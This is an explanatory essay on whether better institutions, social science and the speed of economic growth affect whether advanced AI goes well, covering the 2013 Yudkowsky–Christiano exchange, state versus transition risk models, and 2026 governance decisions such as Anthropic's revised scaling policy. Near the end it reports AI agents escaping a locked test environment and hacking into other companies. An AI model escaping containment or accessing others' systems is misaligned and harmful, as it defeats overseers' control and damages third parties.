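# How better institutions and social science could affect whether advanced AI goes well

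## How can better institutions affect how AI turns out?

Advanced AI means artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds skilled people at most intellectual work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper from the research group Forethought, says that today's systems already help write the code for new ones, and that leading AI companies increasingly talk of having them do more of the work of designing their successors. The companies both hope and fear that this would radically speed up progress. Another Forethought paper, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, says that AI that could stand in for human researchers would probably squeeze decades of scientific and technical development into years or months. That could bring much longer healthy lives and great material abundance, but it would also bring formidable problems. The most widely discussed is that AI systems might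 take control away from people.

AI goes well if people keep control of very capable systems, the world avoids catastrophe, no small group uses the technology to seize power, and the benefits reach most people. It goes badly if any of these fails. For example, AI has gone badly if a dictator controls a perfectly obedient system, and better engineering would not prevent this.

People in companies, ministries, legislatures and armies choose which AI systems to build, how long to test them and when to stop. Institutions, in the broad sense, are the organisations and standing rules through which people form beliefs and act together. It seems plausible that better institutions would improve the odds that advanced AI goes well, and that better forecasting, public debate and social science would help too, though this is less obvious than it may first appear.

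### The exchange of 2013

The disagreement was sharp in a June 2013 exchange on LessWrong, a discussion site. *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (Yudkowsky, 2013) asked whether slower growth might leave more time to work out how to make "friendly AI" (AI with safe goals). Its author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies that problem. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who later founded the Alignment Research Center, replied that growth also speeds up most of the good things people are working on. He listed education, methods of discourse, more efficient charity, governance, all of the social sciences and collective decision-making, which is how groups, from committees to groups of states, form beliefs and choose actions. He contrasted these with war, terrorism and accidents, which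 he thought covered basically every way that things go really badly at present. He wrote that it was easy to think of scenarios in which war or terrorism made AI more likely to go badly and better decision-making made it more likely to go well.

Yudkowsky asked for a specific scenario in which one of these things would save the world faster than computer science destroys it. Terrorism was the item that baffled him most. He wanted specifics because a critic can point to the weak steps in a scenario but can't test a general hope that nice things lead to other nice things. Christiano found the demand strange, "because that just doesn't seem like how reasonable reasoning works." He expected competence to help across a wide range of situations, without knowing which would arise, but he sketched a few scenarios anyway.

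### From a social condition to an outcome

Christiano briefly sketched how better institutions could help. Someone deciding whether to run an AI system or wait correctly waits. Someone argues that one line of research is safer than another, and the argument sways listeners only if it is right. Someone notices that an approach is failing and changes course. He also described how worse conditions could do harm. People trying to win a war or avert a social collapse have strong motives that conflict with the general good, so they run a less safe system or pursue a less safe line of research. He added that competent policy-makers might nationalise AI projects, help researchers to coordinate or pay for more safety-conscious work, but are less likely to do so while dealing with another emergency.

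In all of these stories, a social condition changes who makes a decision about AI, or what those people know, want, or are under pressure to do. That changes the decision, which changes the outcome.

Institutions can help or harm each part of a decision about whether to delay an AI system. Suppose a company has just trained a system stronger than any before it, and its testers report behaviour they cannot explain. Law and company rules determine who can order a halt, whether that is the chief executive alone or a regulator as well. What the decision-makers know depends on whether the testers' report reached them with its most serious findings intact, and on whether anyone can give a decent estimate of what the behaviour means. Their willingness to wait depends partly on whether colleagues, investors and voters reward caution. The pressure on them to proceed depends on how close the nearest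 rival is, or on whether the country is at war and the military wants the system within the month.

Even when a company is right to delay releasing an AI system, the benefit depends on what happens next. The delay improves the outcome if testers use the time to find and fix a fault. If a competitor releases a system with the same fault four weeks later, the company has delayed the world's exposure to that fault by four weeks.

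Yudkowsky pointed out that Christiano's sketches describe someone deciding correctly but don't explain why. He asked how faster growth would produce the correct decision, and the same question applies to better schools or better charities. When another commenter asked whether a world with dumber politicians would have better odds, he said he couldn't think of a difference it would make, because he already expected almost all such decisions to go wrong. But he worried that he was failing to imagine ways that worse politicians could make things worse. If they could, then the present ones are already preventing some harm, and better ones might prevent more.

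*Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013), an essay by Brian Tomasik for the Center on Long-Term Risk, includes suggestions from the researcher Carl Shulman. He argued that, on Yudkowsky's own model, most of the value of MIRI's work comes from the prospect that major institutions will be collectively foolish or ignorant about AI. Making those institutions less foolish would therefore be another way to address the same problem. Shulman suggested forecasting tournaments, "science courts" for settling technical disputes, prediction markets and research on how to do research.

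### Broad and targeted interventions

People who want to influence AI can try to fix a specific problem or to strengthen society in general. In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, the philosopher Nick Beckstead (2013) described a spectrum from targeted to broad efforts. Targeted efforts aim at a specific effect, such as stopping an asteroid. Broad efforts rely on ripple effects that nobody can foresee in detail. Curing a child's blindness, for example, helps the child, frees the parents' time, and makes the child a more productive adult, all of which affects other people in turn. Educating talented young people is near the broad end of the spectrum, and teaching children to be good stewards of the future is somewhere in between. In a talk that summer, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future* (2013), Beckstead described the choice as one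 between working on particular pivotal challenges and raising humanity's capacity to deal with many possible ones.

Work on institutions can be broad or targeted. Broad work makes society better at handling many problems, including AI, while targeted work addresses AI directly, as safety research does. For example, a law requiring outside testing of powerful AI models is targeted, while reforming how a legislature gets scientific advice is broad, though it might also lead to a better testing law.

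The best-known case for broad work is Beckstead's historical example of a reader in 1500 who comes across a telephone in a novel and wants future people to use rapid long-distance communication well. Drafting telephone designs would be a waste of effort, but the reader could help the people who eventually knew what to do by becoming a teacher or defending science against its religious and political enemies. *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, also gives two replies from the philosopher Toby Ord. First, most of the risk to humanity's survival now comes from technologies developed since about the mid-twentieth century, so targeted work can address specific dangers that didn't exist in 1500. Second, broad work already receives tens of thousands of times more money, so targeted work is far more neglected.

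Ord's first reply looks strong for AI, because researchers in 2026 can take AI systems apart and test them. A narrower version of Beckstead's argument still matters, because nobody can say in advance which decision about AI will turn out to be the important one, or who will make it.

### Steps, paths and bed nets

The same EA Forum entry distinguishes two properties that the word "broad" conflates: the number of steps between an effort and its effect, and the number of paths between them. Promoting peace has many of both, because peace could reduce the danger in many ways, each through a long sequence of events.

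An intervention is less likely to work if it depends on many steps, but having several paths to the same outcome improves its chances. If an effect requires six steps in sequence, and each has an even chance given the ones before it, the chance that all six happen is one in 64. With twenty independent sequences of that kind, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 27 per cent. But real paths are rarely independent. Many of the paths to safer AI depend on the same few leaders of companies and governments, and if those leaders ignore good advice, every path that relies on advising them fails.

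Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, once heard an extreme version of the argument from ripple effects: that giving to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for bed nets, was more likely to improve the development of superhuman AI than direct work on AI strategy and the mathematics of safe AI. He found this implausible, and writing out the steps shows why. A net would have to save a child who goes to school and earns a living, making the country a little richer or more stable. That would then have to change something in the politics or science of the countries that build AI, which would have to lead a person with authority over an AI system to make a better decision. The early steps have good support, but the later ones are guesses, and the claim about AI depends entirely on them.

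A bed net is a very narrow intervention for preventing malaria, because once people hand it out and hang it up, it keeps mosquitoes off the sleeper. It is broad only when the goal is to improve how AI turns out. Muehlhauser also admitted that people understand ripple effects poorly in general, including those of research like his own institute's. A theorem about safe AI, too, can help only if it reaches someone who is building a system and is willing to change the design.

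Yudkowsky warned of the opposite mistake in the 2013 thread, which is to make an event look nearly impossible by splitting one route to it into a long list of necessary steps and forgetting the other routes. For example, a list of everything that supposedly had to happen for a moon landing would have made the landing look hopeless, but some of the steps would have turned out to be unnecessary. He was defending his own argument about growth, but the warning supports Christiano's side equally well.

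### Differential progress, risk factors and security factors

More progress doesn't help if the danger grows at the same rate. In 2012, Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon therefore proposed "differential intellectual progress", which means prioritising advances that reduce risk over advances that increase it. For AI, work on safety should outpace work on capability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier proposed something similar for technologies, and the EA Forum's *Differential progress* generalises the idea to progress of any kind. Social science may have a role here. In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik judged, without measurements, that advancing social science is probably good on balance, and better per unit of effort than advancing the humanities or the pure natural sciences. Tomasik's reason was that society needs to be more peaceful and reflective before it adopts very powerful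 tools.

A risk factor, such as tension between great powers, raises the probability of catastrophe from other causes, and a security factor, such as competent government, lowers it. The EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* traces both terms to Toby Ord's work in 2020 and applies them to existential catastrophe, meaning the end of humanity or the permanent ruin of its prospects. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord explained how to measure a risk factor by imagining a button that removes all chance of war between great powers this century. The size of that risk factor is how much total risk would fall if someone pressed the button. He remarked that people who worry about human extinction tend to treat a person working on asteroids as one of their own and a person working on relations between China and America as an outsider, although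 the asteroid risk is very low.

Ord still called the concept of a security factor dangerous. Better education may well be a security factor, and so may much of what governments already fund. People worried about catastrophe could therefore use the concept to justify generic good works that millions of others already support, and drop the specific, neglected work where much of the value lies.

### What to ask of each input

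A plausible story of how better institutions affect AI must show how they would change a real decision. It names a kind of person, a choice that person will face, and what the improvement changes about them. For example, a forecast could persuade a minister to fund model testing a year earlier, provided that ministers read forecasts. "Better forecasting helps" does not qualify, because it names neither a person nor a choice.

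Efforts to improve institutions could also make AI turn out worse, even when they are well intended. Tomasik worried that the forecasting and decision-making tools on Shulman's list would indirectly speed up technology, and that armies might use them to accelerate an arms race. An institution can become more competent while its aims stay bad. Even caution can backfire if it spreads unevenly. If the people racing for breakthroughs keep their pace while everyone else slows down to reflect, the more careful people will have less say in the result.

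Some reforms could affect AI much sooner than others. A new procedure for passing test results to a board could matter within a month, though a war could undo it in a day. A child who starts school under a better curriculum this year will not run a ministry or an AI company for decades.

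## Is faster progress in general good or bad for AI outcomes?

General progress includes better governance and better social science, but also faster AI research. If growth speeds up all three, advanced AI arrives sooner and the world has fewer years to prepare for it. A reform that makes a country richer and better run could then do harm on balance. This worry started the 2013 exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano.

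### The argument for slower growth

Yudkowsky pictured a race between capability research, which makes AI systems more powerful, and safety research, which makes powerful systems safe to run. He expected safe AI to need a mathematical theory of how a system can improve itself without losing its goals. Researchers would have to develop that theory one idea at a time, because each idea builds on the last. Capability research looked easier to him to split up, because many teams could each build a piece and somebody could cobble the pieces together. More computing power would also help capability research.

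Growth adds money and people to both capability and safety research, but on this view capability research benefits more. Suppose that at today's rate of growth, capability research would take 20 years to produce advanced AI and safety research would take 18 to produce a safety theory, so the theory would be ready first. Now suppose faster growth halves the time for capability research but cuts the time for safety research by only a third. Advanced AI would then arrive after 10 years and the theory after 12. If safety research could be divided among many people as easily as capability research, its time would also halve, to nine years, and the theory would still come first. The argument therefore depends on capability research being easier to divide.

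Yudkowsky argued that a richer world has more donors and more geniuses to spare for capability research as well as for safety. He didn't propose sabotaging the economy, since any deliberate attempt would have a very small effect and many such attempts would be risky. He wanted to know whether a decent person should take or avoid a chance to help the economy grow. Later in the discussion he sharpened the question by asking whether the world would be better or worse placed to make AI safe if it had reached its 2013 level of development in 2003. The world is equally rich in both cases, so the comparison leaves out the benefits of wealth itself and isolates the effects of speed.

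### Five claims and two sets of odds

Christiano thought Yudkowsky's argument had too many parts that could fail. In *Beware brittle arguments* (2013), a blog post from the month before, he had warned against arguments that a generally good trend is secretly bad, because they tend to depend on several uncertain propositions and focus on one drawback. He counted five propositions in Yudkowsky's argument. He thought nobody could defend giving any of them more than an even chance, and he put the chance that all five were true at under 1 per cent. Yudkowsky replied with his own odds for each.

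| Claim | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Yudkowsky's odds as a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether AI is safe matters more to the future than anything else | at most 50% | 5:1 to 10:1 | 83–91% |
| Advanced AI will come quite soon, and relevant work has begun | at most 50% | saw no relevance | none |
| Safety depends mainly on having a theory of stable goals | at most 50% | 2:1 to 4:1, jointly with the next claim | 67–80% |
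| The theory is hard mainly because its ideas must come in sequence | at most 50% | jointly with the claim above | as above |
| A 1% boost to the economy this year noticeably changes how far people split up AI work | at most 50% | 10:1 or better | at least 91% |

Five even chances multiply to about 3 per cent, so Christiano's total of 1 per cent implies that he gave the five claims an average probability of about 40 per cent or less. He guessed that if the whole story were true, a sustained 1 per cent rise in productivity might make the future 0.1 per cent worse, and a single year of it 0.002 per cent worse. With a 1 per cent chance that the story is true, the expected harm from that year is 0.00002 per cent, or one part in five million. Christiano called this ridiculously tiny and expected almost any other effect of growth to outweigh it.

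Yudkowsky's odds multiply to roughly 50 to 66 per cent. That range probably understates his confidence, because he did not treat the claims as independent. If the safety of AI decides the whole future, then growth can affect the future only through AI, and the claim about the 1 per cent boost is hardly a separate question. Leaving it out raises the range to 56 to 73 per cent. He accused Christiano of making the argument look improbable by cutting it into pieces, and said it really had only two: growth puts more resources into both safety and capability research, and if either kind of work is easier to split up, it is more likely to be capability work.

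Christiano disagreed, arguing that a story that depends on one particular sequence of events really is less likely than its denial, because the denial can come true in many ways. He added that most surprising events that did happen were unlikely beforehand. Another commenter searched the psychology literature for the error Yudkowsky had described and found a related one. Tversky and Koehler showed in 1994 that people give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than to death from natural causes, although the two descriptions cover the same deaths. Dividing up a question differently therefore changes people's answers, but the experiments don't show which division gives better ones.

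Putting Yudkowsky's probabilities into Christiano's estimate of the damage gives a harm of about 0.001 per cent for each year of faster growth. That is at least fifty times Christiano's figure but still very small, so faster growth is bad overall only if its benefits are even smaller.

### What growth leaves behind

Christiano's case for growth starts from the idea that speeding up everything equally would change only the dates, so what matters is which things speed up less than others. In *The value of prosperity* (May 2013), he asks what would happen if everyone's real income rose by 1 per cent. The main effect would be that the things people pay for happen sooner. Ageing and natural disasters would not speed up, while wars, accidents and the depletion of resources would speed up somewhat, but by less than 1 per cent. A faster-growing world would therefore go through fewer wars and accidents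 before reaching any given level of technology. It would also get more from each person's education, because people would learn and work more efficiently but age no faster.

The size of this effect depends on how far away AI is. Suppose the chance of a major war is an illustrative 0.5 per cent a year and advanced AI is 20 years off. If everything people do goes 1 per cent faster, AI arrives about 72 days sooner. That leaves less time for a war to start before AI arrives, and lowers the chance of one by about 0.1 percentage points. If AI is three years off, the same speed-up brings it only 11 days closer and lowers the chance by about 0.015 points.

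Christiano guessed that the benefit from avoiding war was several orders of magnitude larger than the harm from hurrying AI research. The illustrative figures give a smaller gap. If progress is 1 per cent faster for one year, AI arrives a hundredth of a year sooner, which removes 0.005 percentage points of war risk. If a war would make the future a tenth worse, the gain is 0.0005 per cent of the future's value. That is 25 times the harm at Christiano's odds, but less than half the harm at Yudkowsky's. Reasonable people could therefore disagree about whether faster progress is good or bad on net, but the effect is tiny either way.

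The calculation also assumes that growth changes nothing except speed, but the cause of the growth may matter more than the growth itself. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that research is such a small part of the world economy that almost anything can outweigh the effect of growth on it. For example, a cold war between America and China would slow the economy but speed up military technology. Another commenter replied that high growth with total peace would be much better than the reverse, since a nation at war is less likely than a company to be content with a limited AI system.

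Tomasik collected arguments on both sides in the Center on Long-Term Risk essay. Growth increases trade, which makes people more sympathetic to foreigners and may prevent wars. But it also lets more countries afford to join an arms race. Much of the benefit of growth comes from being rich, and a slow-growing world also gets rich eventually. Tomasik imagined people in the Middle Ages developing technology so fast that they were close to building general AI. Their beliefs and institutions would have improved quickly too, but probably not as much as they actually did over the following centuries.

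### State risk and transition risk

Some dangers grow with the time the world spends exposed to them, and others come from taking a particular step. Faster progress affects these differently, and a short derivation shows how. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), an economics paper from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, gives a general version of this derivation.

Let A be the level of technology and v the speed at which the world moves up through the levels, in levels per year. State risk is danger that accumulates for as long as the world stays in a given condition, such as having nuclear weapons on alert. Call the hazard per year at each level h(A). The world spends 1/v years on each level, so the total hazard over all levels is

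H = ∫ h(A) / v dA

and the chance of getting through safely is e^(−H). Doubling the speed halves H. For example, with ten levels, a year on each and a hazard of 1 per cent a year, H is 0.1 and the chance of catastrophe is 9.5 per cent. At twice the speed it is 4.9 per cent.

Transition risk is danger that the world meets once, in passing from one condition to another, however long the passage takes. Switching on the first AI system of a new and poorly understood kind is an example. If each level carries a fixed danger k(A), a faster world meets more of these dangers per year, so the hazard per year is k(A) × v. But it also spends only 1/v years on each level. The speed cancels:

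H = ∫ k(A) dA

If each of ten steps carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, the total chance is about 9.6 per cent, whether the steps take ten years or two.

Faster progress could also make each step more dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this by making the hazard per year proportional to v^ζ, so the hazard per level is proportional to v^(ζ−1). State risk has ζ = 0 and pure transition risk has ζ = 1. If ζ is above 1, running two dangerous experiments at once is riskier than running them one after the other, so faster progress raises the total risk. With ζ = 2, doubling the speed in the ten-level example raises the chance of catastrophe from 9.5 to 18 per cent.

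In Yudkowsky's argument, the step of building AI becomes less dangerous the longer we wait, because each year allows more thinking about how to take it safely. In the notation above, k shrinks over time. Christiano's point about war is an argument from state risk. They therefore mostly disagreed about which kind of danger is larger and how much waiting reduces the danger of building AI.

### Bostrom on the speed of AI

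Bostrom distinguished state risk from "step risk", another name for transition risk, in chapter 14 of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He imagined a lever that speeds up or slows down the large-scale development of civilisation, and asked which way to pull it. If most of the danger comes from the state the world is in, slowing down to survive is a mistake.

Bostrom leaned towards having more time before advanced AI arrives. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, he judged the state risks of the world before AI to be low compared with the step risk of AI itself. Hurrying through a fairly safe period gains little and leaves less time to prepare for the dangerous step.

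He applied this to computer hardware, and the Center on Long-Term Risk essay summarises his reasons for not welcoming faster progress there. Faster hardware may bring AI sooner, and it may favour brute-force methods, which produce systems that are harder to understand. It could also build up a stock of unused computing power, so that AI improves very abruptly when someone finds the missing software ideas. And it lowers the cost of entry, which lets more groups, including extreme ones, compete to build AI. Tomasik doubted the point about brute force, since a computer copy of a human brain would be a brute-force design and might be easier to control than a more elegant one.

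Bostrom also recognised a strong reason to prefer speed. Most people alive now will die within a century, and advanced technology might save them. Someone who cares mainly about them should therefore accept more risk for faster progress than someone who cares equally about all future generations. The reading guide adds an objection to his low estimate of the state risks, based on the "Great Filter", which is whatever explains why nobody has seen signs of other civilisations. If something usually destroys civilisations at about humanity's stage, the present may be more dangerous than it looks. This is weak evidence, because the filter could just as well be that life rarely gets started.

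### Does wealth buy safety?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the most developed case for faster progress. Their first result doesn't rely on economics. Suppose all danger is state risk, so the hazard at any time depends only on the level of technology. If the hazard never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain eventually, and speed can't make it more likely. If the hazard does fall towards zero, moving faster brings the safe period closer and reduces the total risk. Stopping is the worst choice, because the world then stays exposed to some hazard forever. They imagine repeatedly resetting the world to 1924. The hazard might be lower that year, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again each time, and after enough repeats one would end in catastrophe.

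This gives no reason to expect the hazard to fall, so they add a planner who decides each year how much consumption society gives up for safety, by banning risky production or paying for services such as pandemic detection. The hazard is proportional to A^α × x^β, where A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that society keeps. New technology raises the hazard if that share stays the same. But because β is larger than α, society can always make itself safer by holding consumption constant and spending all further gains on safety.

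A poor society in this model spends nothing on safety, because extra consumption is worth a lot to it. A rich society gains less from extra consumption and has more to lose in a catastrophe, so it spends on safety. If the value of extra consumption falls fast enough as people get richer, the hazard rises, peaks and then falls quickly enough to leave a real chance of lasting survival. Economists call a curve of this shape a Kuznets curve and have used it to describe pollution. If the value of extra consumption falls more slowly, catastrophe is eventually certain.

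Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate an example in which the economy grows by 2 per cent a year and the hazard today is 0.1 per cent a year. The hazard peaks about 25 years from now, and the chance of surviving for good is about 65 per cent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. This result assumes that the planner makes the best choice every year.

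The paper's counterexample shows what happens without such a planner. It assumes that safety measures improve only with time, so that the hazard at time t is A divided by (1 + t)², where A is the level of technology. If technology grows in proportion to the square root of 1 + t, the total hazard over all time is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 per cent. If it grows in proportion to (1 + t)^1.5, the total hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Yudkowsky's claim about AI has the same structure, with safety ideas developing at their own pace and the technology advancing whether or not they are ready.

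Transition risk also complicates the result. Without a planner, faster progress is harmful if ζ is above 1. With a planner, once society has started spending on safety, the threshold rises to 5 at the simulation's values for the other quantities. But this higher threshold depends on safety measures that can cover many experiments at the same cost as one. Testing wastewater for new diseases is such a measure, whereas protective equipment has to be bought for every laboratory. AI safety includes both kinds of measure. A general method for reading a model's internal workings could protect against many systems, but testers still have to examine each new model.

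Critics have attacked the link between wealth and safety. In a forum discussion of an earlier draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman replied that consumption is not the main factor. Countries may build dangerous weapons and technology because they fear being conquered, and they can have that fear at any level of wealth. The forum post *Summary: High risk, low reward* explains the philosopher David Thorstad's objection that the draft made consumption the source of danger, when technology plausibly drives the most worrying risks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the 2024 version avoids Thorstad's criticism because its hazard depends directly on technology. Shulman's criticism still applies, because the model's planner acts for the whole world and has no rivals, while competition between companies and between states is a large part of what makes AI hard to handle.

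If advanced AI arrives within three years, almost none of the safety benefit of greater wealth will come in time. At 2 per cent annual growth, a society gets about 6 per cent richer over that period, which is unlikely to change how much it will sacrifice for safety.

In their revised version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude more cautiously that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". They acknowledge, in a passage that the business newsletter 2PM reprinted in *Strategy* (2026), that faster growth raises transition risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. In that case there is a best speed, which is above zero as long as any state risk exists. This is a good argument against stopping all technology for ever, but it doesn't settle whether AI in 2026 is moving faster or slower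 than the best speed. Even where speed is safer in the long run, it can raise the danger in the short run, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner note in their conference slides (2025) that concern for the short term can justify slowing down.

### Can people do safety work in parallel?

Yudkowsky's claim that safety work is serial was a prediction about a field that barely existed in 2013. Christiano objected that extra growth in 2013 could hardly affect how people divided up the relevant AI work, because most of that work lay in the future. By 2026 a great deal of it is under way, so his objection is now much weaker.

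The prediction about what safety work would consist of has held up less well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026), an economic model of a leading AI company, describes safety research as making models pursue the intended goals, understanding what happens inside them, and testing them. Much of this work is experimental and uses the same chips as capability research. A company can run many of these experiments at once, but it couldn't split up a search for one deep theory that way. The experiments also require the model being studied, so nobody in 2013 could have tested a 2026 system, however much time they had. Extra time is therefore probably worth more once strong models exist than before.

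AI systems now do some AI research. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued in 2026 that current models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago, and that slowing capability gains could give it another year or two. This partly supports Christiano's side, since it means progress speeds up safety work too. But the same models also speed up capability research, and Yudkowsky's argument was about the relative speed of the two.

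Nobody has measured that difference. Gan assumes that quadrupling the computing power for capability research doubles its speed, and that more computing power also speeds up safety research, but with diminishing returns. Testing Yudkowsky's claim would require measuring both relationships and comparing them. Gan treats the productivity of safety research as unknown and asks how high it must be for a regulator to keep both the monthly risk of catastrophe and the delay within promised limits.

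The example uses the AI Futures Project's judgements about the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the regulator allows, so safety research must halve the hazard nearly six times. With every chip working on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the total is about 17 months. The regulator allows 30 months for the whole period. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as the example assumes, no policy can meet both the danger limit and the time limit. One policy that meets both cuts the chance of catastrophe over the period from 75 to 8 per cent at the lowest productivity for which it works. The example shows how much depends on the productivity of safety research, but it isn't evidence of what that productivity is.

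In Gan's model, slowing down also adds months of state risk from the models already in use, and it does not by itself change the risk of the next step. If a company slows down and its researchers learn nothing, the delay therefore makes things slightly worse.

The speed of general economic growth matters much less for AI outcomes than it seemed to in 2013. Shulman suggested to Tomasik that year that AI might be only loosely tied to general growth, and this now looks right. In Gan's example, the computing power available for AI doubles every six months, so an extra 1 per cent equals less than three days of growth in computing power. A government that wants more time before advanced AI would gain very little by slowing its economy, and much more by regulating the few leading AI companies. Someone who improves schools or public administration need not worry much that the extra growth will speed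 up AI.

### The direction of progress

By 2014 Christiano had come to think that the overall speed of progress has little effect on the long run, and that its direction matters about ten times as much. If the world of 1800 had been replaced with the world of 1900, the nineteenth century would have been much more pleasant to live in, but after that the same things would have happened a hundred years sooner. Most problems that could permanently damage civilisation come from human activity, so faster progress brings both the problems and the means of solving them sooner.

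The remaining dangers are those that build up over time regardless of how fast technology advances. Christiano argued that bringing progress forward by a year is worth exactly the risk these dangers would have added in that year, which is the same formula as for state risk. He put the combined risk from natural disasters and hostile aliens below 0.01 per cent a year. Almost any improvement in how people handle dangerous technology would be worth more than that. He preferred better collective decision-making to automation for this reason, and thought it more useful to understand where AI is going than to speed up its development.

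A commenter objected that people know how to speed up progress but have no reliable way to change its direction, or to know that the new direction is better. This objection is serious because if direction matters ten times as much but is twenty times as hard to change, working on speed is the better choice. Christiano answered that research on institutions and decision-making had succeeded before and still had room for more work. He didn't measure how hard such work was, and he admitted he was a little hesitant about his view because it was unpopular.

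Redirecting research also avoids the main drawback of slowing it. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues that a science policy programme could direct scientists' efforts towards goals other than acceleration without trying to slow science down, and that several years of this could be quite valuable if advanced AI might come soon.

Christiano guessed that progress in the social sciences helps on average and that progress in the hard sciences does harm. His test was whether progress helps people solve problems faster than they create them. Tomasik held a similar view with more exceptions. In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, he guessed that popularising pure sciences such as mathematics and physics does more good than harm, but he was less sure about computer science and neuroscience. Some technology also spreads wisdom, as the internet did by making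 Wikipedia possible. General education speeds up both technology and wisdom, so he favoured education that crosses disciplines and includes philosophy. Because the categories overlap so much, he advised people to choose projects by looking at the projects themselves, not the field they belong to.

Like Tomasik, Christiano had no data for his ranking. He also thought that most improvement in institutions comes from people inside organisations trying to make them run better, with economists and other social scientists a distant second.

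## Which decisions about AI would better governance change?

Companies and governments faced five decisions in 2026 that better governance might have changed.

| Decision | Who takes it now | What better governance would supply |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to train or release a system | Company executives and boards | A legal power to stop, held by someone outside the race |
| Whether to report an incident | The company whose system caused it | A duty to look for incidents and report them by a deadline |
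| Whether to let outsiders test | Company executives | Guaranteed access for evaluators, and protection for staff who talk to them |
| Whether to make rules | Legislators and regulators | Officials who understand the technology |
| Whether to intervene in an emergency | Ministers, security agencies and companies | Expertise, contacts and authority, arranged beforehand |

People make bad decisions for different reasons, which call for different remedies. If an official approves a dangerous model because nobody tested it for the danger, better tests would help. If an executive knows about the danger but releases the model because a rival is about to release one, more tests would change little, and only different incentives would help. One way to distinguish these failures is to ask whether the same person would have chosen differently with full information. The *Longtermist institutional reform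 report* from Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, uses a similar division to explain why politicians neglect the future. It adds that well-informed and well-meaning officials sometimes lack the power to act.

### Whether to train or release a system

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy set out levels of capability and the protections each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from an AI governance research institute, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise.

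Firstpost reported that Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor quoted an executive who saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

This was mainly a failure of incentives. Anthropic's leaders already took the dangers seriously, which is why they had written the pledge, and further research would not have reduced what the company stood to lose by pausing alone. Lack of knowledge played a smaller part. Semafor describes the old rule as a binary trigger that required the company to stop training past a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. Nobody can yet be certain of that, so better measurement would make such a rule easier to keep.

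The contents list of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes regular risk reports, external review and commitments related to competitors. Outsiders can learn more about what the company is doing from reports and reviews, but these don't give them the power to stop a training run. Anthropic had issued three more versions by 26 May. Frequent revision may be sensible, but a policy that the company can rewrite four times in about three months does not bind it as a law would.

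The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises worthless. The second conclusion goes too far. Anthropic dropped its promise under competitive pressure, but GovAI points out that frameworks of this kind became a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

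Game theorists call the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to them in July. Suppose two companies score each outcome out of ten. If both wait, each gets 8, and if both race, each gets 5. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. Each company does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 5 instead of 8. A penalty of 4 for racing reverses this, because racing then yields 6 against a rival that waits and 1 against a rival that races. But if the regulator catches only a quarter of violations, the expected penalty is 1 and racing is again the better choice. At that detection rate, the penalty would have to exceed 12 to deter racing. Changing companies' incentives therefore works only if the regulator can find out what they are doing.

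People at the companies have asked for help with both problems. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signers of a statement published on 28 July. The statement, reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow down together. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but does not ask anyone to slow down yet.

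AI companies sometimes pause training without a law requiring it. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its training. But OpenAI paused after the accident, and waiting for a visible accident is a poor defence against a catastrophe.

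Amodei went further than the employees in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators stationed inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain.

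The charge that Anthropic's proposal is self-serving is stronger against some parts of the plan than others. Compulsory assessments cost a small company a larger share of its income, and companies that help write a rule know how to satisfy it. But the waiting period would mostly affect the leading companies, since only they have much stronger models to delay. Legislators could test the charge by asking which companies each clause would burden most. They would need their own technical staff, because a ministry that gets all its expertise from Anthropic can't tell whether the proposal is self-serving.

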